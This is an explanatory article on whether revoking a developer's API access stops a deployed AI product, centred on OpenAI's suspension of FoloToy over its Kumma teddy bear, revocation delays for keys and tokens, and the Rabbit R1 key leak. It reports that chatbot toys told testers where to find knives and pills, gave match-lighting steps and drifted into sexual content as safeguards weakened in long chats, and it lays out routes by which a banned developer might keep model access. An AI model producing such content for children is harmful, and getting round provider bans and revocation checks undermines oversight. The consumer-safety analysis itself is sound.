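# Does revoking a developer's API access stop a deployed AI product?

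## What happens between an AI device and the model that answers for it?

Most talking toys, AI gadgets and chatbot apps rely on an AI model that runs on another company's computers. They send what a person says or types to the model over the internet, then play or show the answer. The provider is the company that runs the model and sells access to it, such as OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. The developer is the company or person that builds a product on the model, called the maker if the product is a device. The developer's software reaches the model through an API (application programming interface), a fixed format that programs use to send requests and receive answers.

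Providers attach conditions to API access. OpenAI's rules against exploiting, endangering or sexualizing minors, for instance, "apply to every developer using our API", according to a company statement in OPB's *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn against AI* (2025). A provider that finds a breach can impose an access ban, which suspends or ends the developer's right to use its models. Whether the product then stops working depends on the systems between the device and the model and on who runs each one.

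Mattel's Hello Barbie doll of 2015 sent a child's voice over Wi-Fi to a server, which picked the most fitting reply from thousands of lines that writers had prepared. *Trouble in Toyland 2025*, a report for the consumer group U.S. PIRG Education Fund (Murray, Cross and colleagues, 2025), identifies the key feature of today's AI toys as a link to a commercially available chatbot, which can produce a new answer to any question. Hello Barbie needed a server, but not a general-purpose model that another company rents to developers.

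### One question, from microphone to loudspeaker

Suppose a child asks Kumma, a $99 teddy bear, why the sky is blue. Kumma's maker, FoloToy, lost its access to OpenAI's models in November 2025. FoloToy publishes instructions for its server software, so the steps between the question and the answer are easier to follow than for most toys. The instructions cover a version that owners can install themselves, and the servers FoloToy runs for customers may differ in detail.

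The toy first has to record the question. Of the toys Murray and colleagues tested, one records only while the child holds a button, another waits for a wake word and keeps recording for ten seconds after the child stops speaking, and a third listens all the time. Curio's Grok, a stuffed rocket, sends about 32 kilobytes a second whenever it is on, according to OwnYourAI's *AI-powered smart toys*, a vendor's summary of a network study.

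The audio passes through the home router to the maker's backend, the server between the device and the model. The household controls only whether the device has a connection. Anyone who captures the traffic can see where it goes, but encryption normally hides the contents. Staff of two US senators captured a Miko 3 robot's traffic and found frequent contact with the maker's servers. In the letter that followed, the Office of Senator Blackburn (2026) still had to ask Miko which AI models its products use.

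In FoloToy's design the backend handles everything from here. As FoloToy's *Using Your Own API* explains, it sends the recording to a speech-recognition service, gets text back, and immediately sends that text to a language model. This second message is the model request, and it has four main parts:

- The API key, a long-lived secret string that identifies the account behind the request.
- The name of the model that should answer.
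- The hidden instructions, which developers call the system prompt. One sample character in FoloToy's *Role Configuration* is "Companion Bunny": the model must praise and encourage the child, use language that a five-year-old understands, and ask for the child's opinion in each response.
- The conversation so far. In this kind of request the model has only the text in front of it, so the backend must send earlier exchanges again if the bear is to "remember" them. FoloToy's default is to send none; some of its examples allow 20.

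The maker controls all four and can add more. In *Hacking An AI Children's Toy*, Thacker (2026) describes using an ordinary Google account to get into the administration panel of another toy, Bondu. The panel held tens of thousands of conversation transcripts and children's names, birth dates, likes and dislikes. Bondu's backend put the child's profile and previous conversations into the prompt, and the application used both OpenAI's GPT-5 and Google's Gemini.

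A filter may check the question before it goes to the model, or the answer before it reaches the child. Outsiders know least about this step. OpenAI told Murray and colleagues that it gives companies some tools for detecting harmful content and monitors its own services for violations, but it remained unclear to them whether toy makers are required to use the tools, or whether they use them at all. FoloToy's *Environment Variables* lists many server settings but none for a content filter. Judging by those settings alone, preventing harmful answers depends on the hidden instructions and whatever safeguards the provider has built into the model.

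The answer comes back as a stream of text. The backend passes it to a speech-synthesis service, and the toy plays the resulting MP3 audio in sequence. FoloToy's default settings use OpenAI for both speech recognition and the answer, and a free service for the voice. With those defaults, a ban on the OpenAI account would stop both speech recognition and the answers. If the maker replaced only the language model, the toy still could not turn speech into text.

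ToyTalk, a research system described in *If My Toy Could Talk* (2026), instead has the user's browser recognize and synthesize speech, so its own server handles only text.

Only the toy's maker can see the whole exchange. Parents see what the maker chooses to show them. Grem and Bondu provide written transcripts, but Miko 3 does not, according to Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2026). The provider receives the contents of each request and knows which account sent it, but it cannot observe the toy directly. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* describes a stable, privacy-preserving code for each end user, which the developer's software has to attach to requests. Without such a code, requests from thousands of toys can arrive under one account, and the provider has no identifier to tell the children apart.

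### What the toy contains

Very little of the processing happens in the toy. OpenAI's *ElatoAI* (2025), a now-archived guide to building a talking device, calls for a small microcontroller, a microphone, an amplifier and speaker, a button and a coloured light. A relay server holds the API key and makes the calls to OpenAI. *Xiaozhi AI Chatbot*, from the chip maker Espressif, describes a similar chain of speech recognition, language model and speech synthesis, so the design is not unique to FoloToy. The toy maker Curio says that without Wi-Fi, its toys "would just be a regular plush".

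Even the backend server can be a modest machine, because it mainly passes messages between services. FoloToy's *Getting Started* lists a minimum of 512 MB of memory, far too little to run a model like the ones Kumma used.

The choice of model is also made on the server, which matters for access bans. In FoloToy's software, the provider, its web address, the API key and the model name are editable lines in a settings file. An operator can change the model behind every toy that uses those settings by editing these lines and running one restart command. The options include OpenAI, Google's Gemini, Anthropic, the Chinese provider Moonshot, and Ollama, a program that runs downloaded models on the operator's own machine. Any other service that accepts requests in OpenAI's format also works. A single character can have its own key and model, which override the general settings.

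Changing the model doesn't require anyone to recall the bear, open it or update its software. The bear could also keep its voice, which comes from a separate service. Kumma's owners could switch models even more simply. Murray and colleagues found that the bear ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o by default and that users could select other models on a web page.

FoloToy's documentation shows only that switching models is technically easy. A different model may follow the same hidden instructions less well, so a maker who cares about that needs to test it before switching. Outsiders may not learn of the change. Curio's fine print names OpenAI and Perplexity as companies that may receive a child's information, but Murray and colleagues could not tell which models its toys used.

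### When the device connects to the provider directly

Some voice products exchange audio with the model provider without routing it through the developer's server. OpenAI's *Connect a browser to GPT-Live* describes a design in which the user's speech and the generated speech travel directly between the browser and OpenAI. The developer's server is still needed to set up the connection. The browser sends it a description of the proposed connection, which the server forwards to OpenAI with the API key, and the server then returns OpenAI's reply to the browser.

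OpenAI's related Realtime API also allows a second method. The developer's server uses its key to obtain a temporary credential, called a token, and passes it to the app, which then connects to OpenAI directly. Under both methods, new conversations depend on the developer's key, so a ban should block them once it takes effect. Conversations already open and tokens already issued may keep working until they end or expire.

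A developer could also put the key inside the app or device. OpenAI's *Best practices for API key safety* warns against this because anyone who extracts the key can make requests on the developer's account. When OpenAI detects a key inside an app in an app store, it disables the key immediately. A product built this way is easier to stop than Kumma, since the developer would have to update every copy with a new key.

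At the other extreme, the model can run in the owner's home. *The Easy Way to Build Interactive AI Toys for Your Kids* describes a do-it-yourself toy whose backend and model both run on an Apple computer. The teddy bear itself again contains only a small board with a microphone and speaker. The toy's answers don't depend on an account that a provider could ban.

### Where someone can cut the service

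An ordinary cloud-connected toy has at least six points where someone can interrupt it. One is the intermediary, a cloud platform, reseller or routing service that passes its customers' requests to a provider's model. FoloToy's settings include two such platforms, Microsoft's Azure and Amazon's Bedrock.

| Point of control | Who can cut it | What the maker can still do |
|---|---|---|
| One API key | The provider or the developer | Create another key, if the account is in good standing |
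| The developer's account | The provider | Appeal, or look for another route to a model |
| One model version, for all customers | The provider | Name a different version in the settings |
| The intermediary's service | The intermediary, or a provider that stops supplying it | Go to the provider directly, or to another intermediary |
| The backend | The maker, or the company that hosts the server | Move the server, if the maker still wants to run it |
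| The device's own software | The maker, through an update | Send another update, if the device still accepts one |

Only the second row is an access ban in the full sense. Revoking a key is often routine maintenance. OpenAI advises developers to replace keys regularly and to revoke the old one once the new one works. Withdrawing a model version affects every developer who uses it, regardless of their conduct. OpenAI has announced that it will shut down gpt-4o-transcribe, a speech-recognition model, on February 26, 2027, and a toy that relies on it will need a different model.

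In the last two rows, a maker has more power than any provider. Thacker found that Bondu's administration panel could update the toys' built-in software and reboot them remotely. A maker with such tools could silence its toys or make them play a recall notice. OpenAI can refuse to answer requests, but its API key gives it no control over the bear.

The owner can of course cut the connection too, by switching off the toy or the Wi-Fi. That works one home at a time.

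### Four meanings of "stopped"

When someone says that a ban "stopped" an AI product, the claim can mean any of these:

1. The banned account gets no answers from the provider.
2. The product no longer uses that provider's models by any route.
3. The device no longer talks.
4. The product is no longer on sale.

A ban directly affects only the account, and its other effects depend on what other people do next. The toy's maker may reach the same provider's models through a second account or an intermediary, so the product still runs on the provider's technology. If the maker switches to a competitor, the toy can keep talking without the provider's models. Shops can stop selling a toy while thousands of them still work in children's bedrooms, or keep selling one after its servers have closed.

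Each claim also needs different evidence. The provider can confirm from its own records that it has shut an account. Outsiders find it much harder to establish which model a toy now uses, as the senators' letter to Miko illustrates, and usually the maker has to disclose it. Anyone can check whether a toy is on sale, and any owner can check whether it talks. But an owner cannot tell from a toy's silence what caused it. The maker's server may have failed, the provider may have withdrawn a model, or the developer may have reached a monthly spending limit. OpenAI notes that strict enforcement of such limits can block legitimate requests.

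## Did the Kumma teddy bear stop working when OpenAI banned its maker?

Kumma stopped working only briefly, if at all. FoloToy took the bear off sale for about ten days in November 2025, then brought it back with a choice of models that included OpenAI's latest. OpenAI has since said twice that the ban still stands, while FoloToy has continued to say that its toys use OpenAI's models. Nobody seems to have published a test of whether the bears already in people's homes kept working in the meantime.

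### What the testers heard

Murray and colleagues published *Trouble in Toyland 2025*, the 40th in a series of toy-safety reports from the U.S. PIRG Education Fund (PIRG), on November 13, 2025. The report covers choking hazards and toxic materials, but the team also tested toys with chatbots. They bought four: Kumma, Curio's Grok rocket, the Miko 3 robot and Robot MINI. Robot MINI couldn't stay connected to the internet long enough for a full test, which left three.

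The researchers examined inappropriate content, features that encourage long use, privacy and parental controls. They asked each toy about dangerous household objects and about mature topics, namely sex, drugs and violence. They raised the mature topics early in a conversation and again in sessions lasting ten minutes to an hour. On Grok and Miko 3 they set the user's age to 5. Kumma had no age setting, and FoloToy gave no age range for it. The results are examples of what the toys can do, not failure rates, because a chatbot can answer the same question differently each time.

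Kumma performed worst in the tests. Using its default model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, it told the researchers where to find knives, pills, matches and plastic bags, sometimes while advising them to ask an adult. In short conversations about sex or drugs, it tended to give a little information and then change the subject. In long ones, it discussed sexual subjects in growing detail and brought up others that the researchers hadn't mentioned.

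The team also switched the bear to Mistral Large, a model from the French company Mistral. With that model, Kumma explained step by step how to light a match, while warning that matches are for grown-ups. So the bear gave unsuitable answers with two companies' models, and a ban by OpenAI could remove only OpenAI's.

The failure in long conversations had a known cause. OpenAI had acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards can become less reliable as a conversation gets longer. A toy runs that risk only if its backend keeps sending earlier exchanges back to the model, which Miko 3's mostly didn't do. When a researcher told the robot his favourite colour and immediately asked what it was, it couldn't say. This limited memory made it a duller companion but also made it harder to steer into inappropriate responses.

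Grok kept to its limits even in long sessions. Yet it may also use OpenAI's technology, because Murray and colleagues thought that at least three of the four toys relied partly on some version of ChatGPT. If they were right, toys with the same supplier behaved very differently, and much of the difference probably came from what each maker had added. Unlike some of its competitors, FoloToy did not claim on its website to have robust guardrails.

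### The ban and the sales pause

The report came out on a Thursday. The next day, November 14, OpenAI confirmed to PIRG by email that it had "suspended this developer for violating our policies", according to the technology news site Futurism. OPB reported on November 20 that the suspension had happened "earlier this week", which would be a few days later, but Futurism's date is more specific. Neither outlet reported when FoloToy's requests began to fail, and OpenAI did not say in its statement whether it had closed one account or every account it could link to the company.

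OpenAI revoked FoloToy's access because of what the bear said. The policy it cited prohibits endangering or sexualizing minors but doesn't bar children's toys. OpenAI had told Murray and colleagues that nobody under 13 may use its models, but it let other companies build toys on them and expected those companies to keep children safe.

FoloToy at first promised to withdraw only Kumma. By that Friday it had suspended sales of all its products and announced a company-wide safety audit. *Building AI Toys for Families*, an essay FoloToy published the following month, describes the pause as the company's own choice, not a regulatory requirement, and attributes it to the concerns about Kumma's answers.

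Safety concerns plausibly explain the first step, since FoloToy promised to withdraw Kumma before news broke that OpenAI had suspended the company. The wider pause is harder to explain by safety alone. Every FoloToy toy that relied on the same OpenAI account would have lost access at once, which would have given the company a practical reason to stop taking orders.

A pause in sales affects only new buyers. We can only infer from the system's design what the bears already in people's homes did between November 14 and 24. A Kumma left on GPT-4o should have stopped answering once OpenAI began refusing FoloToy's requests, unless FoloToy had already changed the default on its server. A Kumma set to Mistral still had a working language model, but the ban would have silenced it too if FoloToy's own servers relied on OpenAI for speech recognition, as its published software does by default.

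FoloToy could replace both services in its server settings, so the bears may have been silent for days or only for as long as it took to change those settings.

### Where the Coze report came from

The best clue from those weeks suggests that FoloToy quickly switched Kumma to another chatbot. The news agency AFP checked FoloToy's website on a Thursday and found Kumma still on sale despite the announced pause. According to the site, the bear now ran on a chatbot from Coze, a platform owned by the Chinese technology company ByteDance. The report of the move to Coze traces back to this AFP story, whose only source for it was FoloToy's site. FoloToy didn't immediately respond to AFP's questions.

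The Thursday in AFP's story was more likely November 20 than November 27. It can't have been before November 20, because the story mentions OpenAI's suspension. AFP presents the bear being on sale as a contradiction of FoloToy's sales pause, which was supposed to be in force on November 20. By November 27, FoloToy had announced that sales were open again. If the earlier date is right, FoloToy was advertising a replacement for OpenAI within six days of the ban, and the sales pause was less complete than the company had told PIRG.

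The website shows only what FoloToy advertised. Coze is a platform, so its name doesn't identify the model that wrote the answers. FoloToy could still have been using OpenAI even if it moved to Coze, because its software can use several providers at once.

### GPT-5.1 appears in the owners' menu

On November 24, FoloToy announced that it was selling its toys again. It had completed what it called "a full week of rigorous review", strengthened its content moderation and added new safety rules through its cloud system.

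The first sign that OpenAI's models might be back was in the web portal where owners choose a model for their bear. Landymore's Futurism article, *OpenAI Restores GPT Access for Teddy Bear That Recommended Pills and Knives*, reported that the options included GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking, OpenAI's newest models at the time.

The headline states as fact that OpenAI restored FoloToy's access, but the article says only that OpenAI was "seemingly" allowing the company to use its models again. Landymore asked both companies whether OpenAI had officially reinstated the toy maker, and neither replied. It was also unclear which model the bear used if its owner didn't choose one from the menu.

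A name in a menu is weak evidence of a working connection. But OpenAI had released GPT-5.1 only that month, so these two entries weren't left over from before the scandal. Someone at FoloToy added them in November, either shortly before the ban or after it.

Landymore also suggested that the safety overhaul consisted largely of replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5.1. OpenAI had presented GPT-5 as a safer model when it released it that summer, so the change could have helped. FoloToy gives the credit to its own rules and filters. Since the company seems to have changed the model and the filters in the same week, an outsider can't tell how much each contributed. (The article also attributes Kumma's tips on where to find knives, pills and matches to Mistral. In PIRG's own report those answers came from GPT-4o, and only the match-lighting instructions came from Mistral.)

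PIRG retested the bear after the changes and found it "better behaved", according to FoloToy, which quotes the follow-up report. In December, Combs (2025) reported in *The National* that PIRG said FoloToy had changed the toy after an internal audit.

FoloToy says that the new protections apply whichever model is in use and that owners can't alter them. The toy offers several models, and in PIRG's first round of tests, GPT-4o and Mistral Large gave different kinds of bad answers. A good result on one model is therefore limited evidence that the protections work on the others.

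### Two companies, two answers

In December 2025, FoloToy's chief executive told NBC News that the toys ran partly on GPT-5. OpenAI said the ban was still in effect. In an essay published the same month, FoloToy avoided the dispute by stating that its toys don't rely on any single model provider by default.

PIRG revisited the case in March 2026, in a report on how AI companies supervise the developers who pay for their models. FoloToy was still claiming to offer GPT-5.1, but OpenAI told PIRG that FoloToy's access was still revoked. Landymore's *Children's Toys Are Shipping With Adult AI Inside Them* gives three possible explanations. FoloToy might be making a false claim, it might have opened a new account under another name, or it might be running one of the models that OpenAI lets anyone download. Two other possible explanations are that FoloToy is getting the model through an intermediary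 or that OpenAI restored its access without announcing it.

The two companies' statements look incompatible, but under some of these explanations both could be true.

| Explanation | Is FoloToy's claim to use GPT-5 or GPT-5.1 true? | Is OpenAI's statement that access is revoked true? |
|---|---|---|
| False claim by FoloToy | No | Yes |
| A second account | Yes | Yes, for the account it closed |
| An intermediary | Yes | Yes, for direct access |
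| A downloadable OpenAI model | No, since GPT-5.1 is not one of them | Yes |
| Quiet reinstatement | Yes | No |

**FoloToy's claim may have been false.** This is the simplest explanation, because it requires no hidden route to the model. FoloToy also had a motive, since it was recovering from a scandal over GPT-4o and could benefit from naming a newer model with a better reputation for safety. The menu entries in March might have been out of date, but that can't explain December, when the chief executive made the claim directly to a news organization. Lying then would have been risky, because the news organization could ask OpenAI about the claim, and did.

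FoloToy may have opened a second OpenAI account. It would have needed only a new key in its settings file, and keys are easy to get. When PIRG signed up as a developer, OpenAI asked for little more than an email address and a credit card. This shows that FoloToy could have opened another account, but not that it did. The main objection is that it would have been advertising its evasion for months while journalists and PIRG kept asking OpenAI about the company by name.

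OpenAI might still have missed it. The company told PIRG that it uses classifiers, programs that sort text into categories, to detect uses that harm minors. These programs look for harmful content, so they would have had less to detect if Kumma produced less of it after its overhaul.

FoloToy may have reached OpenAI's models through an intermediary. Its software supports Microsoft's Azure, which sells access to those models. If FoloToy was a customer of Azure or a similar platform, OpenAI's report that it had cut off the toy maker and the toy maker's report that it used GPT-5 could both be true. The chief executive's word "partly" would also fit a backend that draws on several suppliers. There is no evidence, however, that FoloToy got OpenAI's models through such a platform. Coze is another intermediary, but AFP's story gives no sign that it was supplying OpenAI's models to the bear.

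OpenAI publishes some open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without an account. A toy that used one would contain OpenAI technology, and the ban would not affect it. But GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 aren't available in that form, so FoloToy would still have had to give the model the wrong name. That would be a milder version of the false claim.

In November, the natural explanation seemed to be that OpenAI had quietly reinstated FoloToy, because the new menu entries and the toy's return to sale came at almost the same time. That explanation now looks weak, because OpenAI, which can check its own records, contradicted it in December and again in March. For it to be true, either OpenAI's spokespeople were wrong both times, or OpenAI let FoloToy back in and then banned it again without telling anyone.

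The last two explanations are therefore the weakest. The published evidence doesn't show whether the explanation is a false claim, a second account or an intermediary. A second account or an intermediary would make both companies' statements accurate, while a false claim wouldn't require OpenAI to have missed anything.

OpenAI could narrow this down by saying whether it searched for FoloToy's traffic on other accounts and platforms or only confirmed that the original account was closed. According to Landymore, it has refused to give any meaningful clarification.

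### The 2026 tests

PIRG tested seven chatbot toys for *Trouble in Toyland 2026*, published on November 17, 2026, a year after the ban. Kumma had failed badly in long chats the year before, but this time it was among the better toys. It cut off inappropriate conversations even in longer chats, according to Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026).

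Two other toys failed much as Kumma had. The GoLabs AI Panda, a $120 stuffed toy, gave the researchers a ten-point list of places to look for knives and explained how to light a match. The Alilo Smart AI Bunny, which its maker markets for children as young as 3, told them where to find bleach, batteries, knives and plastic bags. Both toys gave sexually explicit answers, and their filters became less reliable as the conversation went on.

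The bunny failed PIRG's tests for the second time in 2026. After the 2025 tests, Alilo had told NBC News that it was carrying out a "rigorous and detailed review", but PIRG concluded that whatever the company had fixed wasn't enough.

It is unclear whether the ban explains the difference between FoloToy's bear and Alilo's bunny. The same group publicly criticized both makers, and both promised a review. FoloToy also lost its model provider, and its toy improved. But these are only two companies, and it is not clear who supplies Alilo's model. FoloToy also had other reasons to act, since its sales had stopped just before the holidays and its bear had become the best-known example of what can go wrong with AI toys.

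Daily Voice doesn't say which model Kumma was using when it passed. It could have been a model from OpenAI, one from another provider on the menu, or whichever model was behind the Coze chatbot. The result therefore shows only that the bear on sale in 2026 behaved better than the one PIRG had bought in 2025, not whether the ban removed OpenAI's technology from the bear.

R.J. Cross, who co-wrote PIRG's 2025 report and led the research in 2026, has argued that the public has an interest in knowing which AI model it is dealing with. Kumma's case supports that view. After a year of press coverage and repeated questions to both companies, a parent still couldn't find out from the published record which company's model their child's bear used.

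By then the pressure had shifted from model providers to retailers. On November 23, 2026, more than 155 child-safety groups and experts asked Amazon and eBay to suspend sales of chatbot toys for under-16s until independent tests show they are safe. The coalition had counted more than 50 AI toys on Amazon's US site, priced from $29 to $499. Neither retailer agreed to stop selling the toys in its first response. Amazon pointed to its rule that sellers must obey the law, and eBay said it continually evaluates its policies.

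The letter also asks the two retailers to warn families who have already bought such toys and to offer them refunds. OpenAI's suspension had left it to FoloToy to deal with people who already owned the bear.

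## How soon do revoked keys, tokens and open sessions stop working?

A revoked API key normally stops working within seconds or minutes. Temporary credentials and live voice conversations can last about an hour longer under default settings, and most of a day longer under the maximum settings. These delays are all far shorter than the four months between OpenAI's ban on FoloToy and PIRG's report that FoloToy was still claiming to offer GPT-5.1.

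Cached credentials are any permissions stored before a revocation that still work after it. Whoever has to shut off access needs to know where those permissions are stored and when a server will next check them.

FoloToy's published software sends its API key with every model request, so the provider can refuse each time a child asks a question, without waiting for anything to expire.

A short-lived token that lets an app or device connect directly may keep working after the provider closes the account. In many systems, the token carries its own expiry time and a digital signature, which a server can verify without looking up the account. A server that checks nothing else will accept the token until it expires.

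An open voice session is even harder to cut off. The device keeps one connection open for the whole conversation, and the server may check the credential only at the start. According to OpenAI's *Create client secret*, a session that has already started may continue after its token expires.

### Why a revocation takes time to reach every server

A large provider runs servers in many data centres, and each can work from a nearby copy of the account records. When someone deletes a key, the change has to reach every copy. Engineers call this design eventual consistency because the copies eventually match but can differ until the change reaches them all.

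The Amazon Web Services (AWS) guide *Troubleshoot IAM* describes the delay in Identity and Access Management (IAM), the system that controls who can do what on AWS. Some of the delay comes from sending data between servers and regions. Caching can add more, because a change may not show until a server's stored copy of the earlier record expires.

Providers accept the delay partly because local copies keep the service running during failures. AWS says that if the network between its regions fails, a region can usually keep authorizing customers without reaching the global IAM service. But a region that is cut off also can't receive a revocation.

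Restoring access takes time too. If an administrator disables a user and immediately re-enables them, Microsoft's Exchange Online email service typically takes 35 to 40 minutes to recognize the account, according to Microsoft's *Continuous access evaluation*.

### How long deleted Google keys kept working

The most detailed public measurement is in *Google API keys keep working after you delete them* (Leon, 2026), from the security company Aikido. Leon ran ten trials over two days. In each one he created a Google API key, deleted it, and sent three to five requests a second until several minutes had passed without a valid response. The keys gave access to Gemini, among other services.

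The deleted Google keys kept working for a median of about 16 minutes, with a range of nearly 8 to nearly 23 minutes. Yet users read on Google's deletion screen that a deleted key "can no longer be used to make API requests".

After deletion, the keys still worked for some requests and failed for others. One minute after deletion, 79% of requests succeeded in one trial and 5% in another. Leon then repeated the test five times from machines in the eastern United States, western Europe and south-east Asia. Over the whole period, the median success rate was 22% from Asia and about 49% from the other two regions. He couldn't tell from outside whether routing, caching or something else caused the difference.

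A toy in this position would work intermittently. Its backend might need two successful calls for each exchange, one to recognize the speech and one to get the answer. If each call independently had a 49% chance of succeeding, about a quarter of the exchanges would go through. The child would hear an occasional answer, and a parent could easily mistake the silences for bad Wi-Fi.

Other credentials stopped working much sooner. Leon found that Gemini keys in a newer format stopped working after about a minute, and service account keys, which programs use to identify themselves to Google Cloud, after about five seconds. He also cites earlier research by Eduard Agavriloae, who found a four-second delay for deleted AWS keys. So even a huge service can avoid a 23-minute delay. Google at first declined to fix the problem, then reopened the report as a top-priority bug on May 22, 2026, and may have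 shortened the delay since.

These figures may not hold for a ban, because Leon deleted his own keys, whereas a provider that bans a developer may suspend the whole account through another system, which could be faster or slower. Deleted keys could also work for longer than the 23 minutes he measured, since more frequent requests might have reached a server that was slower to update. Nobody seems to have published the same test for OpenAI's keys.

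### The longest a product could keep getting answers

For a product that uses tokens and live sessions, the delays can follow one another, so the upper limit is their sum:

residual time ≤ propagation delay + remaining token life + maximum session length

The propagation delay is the time until the last server stops accepting the revoked key. Until then, a server with an out-of-date record might still issue a new token, so in the worst case a token lasts its full life after the delay ends. A device could use that token to open a session just before the token expires, and the session could then run to its own limit. The longest that access could last is therefore the propagation delay plus the token's full life plus the session limit. This total applies only if an unexpired token can still open a session and no server checks the account again.

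Official documentation gives these limits:

| Credential | How long it lasts | What can end access sooner, or extend it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Realtime token | 10 minutes by default; 10 seconds to 2 hours allowed | A session may outlast the token, up to 60 minutes in all |
| Google Gemini Live token | By default, 1 minute to start a session and 30 minutes to send messages; each limit must be under 20 hours | Google rejects messages after the second limit, even in an open session |
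| Amazon Bedrock short-term key | Up to 12 hours, or the user's login session if shorter | An administrator can withdraw its permissions earlier |
| Amazon Bedrock long-term key | Until a date the customer sets | The customer can deactivate, reset or delete it |
| Google Cloud service account key | Long-lived | Deleting it doesn't revoke short-lived credentials already issued from it |
| Microsoft Entra access token, standard | 1 hour by default | A service may not notice a deleted account until the token expires |
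| Microsoft Entra access token, with continuous checks | Up to 28 hours | Services can refuse it in near real time, with delays of up to 15 minutes |

The 60-minute limit in the first row comes from OpenAI's *Realtime conversations*. The limit used to be 30 minutes, according to OpenAI's *Developer notes on the Realtime API*. By allowing longer conversations, OpenAI also lengthened the time a session might stay open after access is revoked. An intermediary can set a different limit for the same model. In *GPT Realtime maximum session length 30 minutes*, a question on Microsoft's support forum, Laurence C (2026) complained that Azure was disconnecting European customers after 30 minutes while OpenAI allowed 60. OpenAI's newer GPT-Live interface may have different limits.

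The expiry of a Google token also ends the session, so there is no separate session length to add. Google's *Ephemeral tokens* gives the two default limits, and Google's *Live API* adds that the server rejects messages once the second limit has passed. A device has to reconnect every 10 minutes, but it can use the same token, so reconnecting doesn't end its access any sooner.

Deleting the original key may not be enough to cut off access at cloud platforms that issue temporary credentials. Google Cloud's *Method*, a reference page on deleting service account keys, warns that short-lived credentials issued from a key remain valid after the key is deleted. Amazon Bedrock's short-term keys can last 12 hours, according to AWS's *API keys*. AWS also explains that an administrator can cut off access sooner by attaching a policy that removes the permissions behind the key.

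### A worked example

Suppose a talking toy connects directly to OpenAI's Realtime API with tokens that last the default 10 minutes, and OpenAI bans the maker at 4:00 pm. We don't know how long a ban takes to propagate at OpenAI, so we can use the 23 minutes Leon measured at Google as a pessimistic estimate.

- At 4:23 the last out-of-date server issues a token to the maker's backend.
- At 4:33, just before the token expires, the toy uses it to open a conversation.
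- At 5:33 the conversation reaches the 60-minute limit and ends.

The toy could get answers for up to 93 minutes after the ban. Hardly any real toy would work that long, because most children don't talk to a toy for an hour without a break, and most toys would have requested their last token before the last possible moment. With a propagation delay of one minute, as with the newer Gemini keys, the limit falls to 71 minutes. With OpenAI's maximum token life of two hours and the original 23-minute delay, it rises to 3 hours and 23 minutes.

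On Gemini Live's default settings, a token issued at 4:23 could be used to send messages until 4:53, 53 minutes after 4:00. With the longest token lifetime Google permits, that period would exceed 20 hours.

All these totals assume that the provider doesn't end sessions early. OpenAI runs the server for every session, so it could close the connection as soon as it bans a developer. The published limits don't show whether it does.

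### What changes when the provider keeps checking the account

Microsoft has built a system that can cut off access before a token expires. People and programs sign in to Microsoft's business software with tokens issued by its Entra service. Previously, an email or file service accepted a token until it expired, typically after an hour. Microsoft gives the example of Azure DevOps, its software-development service, which could take up to an hour to react to a deleted account.

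Microsoft first tried shortening token lifetimes, but found that this made its products less pleasant and less reliable to use without removing the risk. It now uses continuous access evaluation, which has been generally available since January 2022. Entra and the services that accept its tokens notify each other directly of events such as a disabled account. Insinuator's *Token Theft in Microsoft Entra ID* (2026) explains that a service can then refuse a token even if its signature is valid and it has not expired.

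With this system in place, Microsoft lengthened token lifetimes to as much as 28 hours, yet a disabled user now loses access within about 15 minutes instead of up to an hour. A token's lifetime is therefore a poor guide to how long access lasts after it is revoked, unless one also knows whether anyone checks the account before the token expires.

In the toy example, the frequency of checking would make this difference:

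| When the provider checks the account | What remains of the sum | Longest residual time |
|---|---|---|
| Only when it issues a token | All three parts | 93 minutes |
| When it issues a token and when a session opens | Propagation delay and session length | 83 minutes |
| Continuously, including during sessions | Propagation delay | 23 minutes |

A key checked on every request belongs with the last row. Continuous checking doesn't remove the propagation delay, because notice of a ban still has to reach the servers that enforce it.

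In Microsoft's system, when several people are editing a document together, a policy change might not remove someone's access until they close the document or the program.

Until recently the system mainly covered people, but a toy's backend is a program. Collab365 Spaces' *Risky Entra apps can lose access tokens within minutes* (2026) describes the closest parallel for programs. Some program identities that an administrator disables or deletes can now lose access to Microsoft Graph, the interface to a company's Microsoft data, within minutes instead of 60 to 90 minutes. The change concerns office data, not AI models, but it suggests that a model provider could cut off a developer's tokens quickly if it chose to build a way to do it.

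### The Rabbit R1 and its exposed keys

The Rabbit R1, a handheld AI assistant, shows what happens to a device when someone revokes a key that its backend needs. On May 16, 2024, a group of hackers and developers called Rabbitude gained access to the source code of the R1's maker, Rabbit. They found API keys written directly into the code. Rabbitude's *rabbit data breach* lists keys for ElevenLabs (which produced the device's voice), an older speech-recognition system on Azure, Yelp, and Google Maps.

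Rabbitude published its findings on June 25, 40 days after it found the keys, and the keys still worked. The group accused Rabbit of knowing about the leak and ignoring it. Rabbit said it learned on June 25 that outsiders claimed to have working keys, and that it began replacing them immediately. It later dismissed an employee whom it blamed for leaking the code.

Replacing the keys interrupted the service. In its running log of the incident, Rabbit (2024) acknowledged "a brief downtime on the devices". Rabbitude's *rabbit failed to properly reset all keys* says that Rabbit revoked one of the four keys improperly, which caused a temporary loss of speech. Gizmodo (2024), relaying the group's account, wrote that the mistake briefly "bricked" the devices, until Rabbit restored its ElevenLabs service.

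The accounts differ on how much stopped. Rabbitude had warned that anyone with the ElevenLabs key could delete the R1's voices, crash Rabbit's backend and make every device useless. Rabbit replied that misuse of the key could temporarily silence the voice but not disable the device's other functions. Neither side published measurements of the outage, so its length and extent are uncertain. On either account, revoking the key for one outside service interrupted devices customers already had, and Rabbit restored them without a recall.

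Rabbit also missed a fifth key, for the email service SendGrid, which Rabbitude had held back. It still worked after the first four had stopped, and Rabbitude proved this by emailing journalists from Rabbit's own address. Rabbit then listed all the secrets it was using and found others that it had not stored properly. Since Rabbit overlooked one of its own keys, a provider that tries to stop a developer key by key may overlook one too.

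### Why a new key restores service and a ban doesn't

Rabbit recovered quickly because it had lost its keys but still had its accounts. As an ElevenLabs customer in good standing, it could issue itself a new key, store it on its server and carry on.

Providers sometimes require such a replacement from developers who have broken no rules. On June 19, 2026, the Gemini API stopped accepting keys that developers had not restricted to particular services. Google had told developers to restrict their existing keys or create new ones. A toy whose maker missed the notice could have stopped talking that day and worked again as soon as the maker updated a setting.

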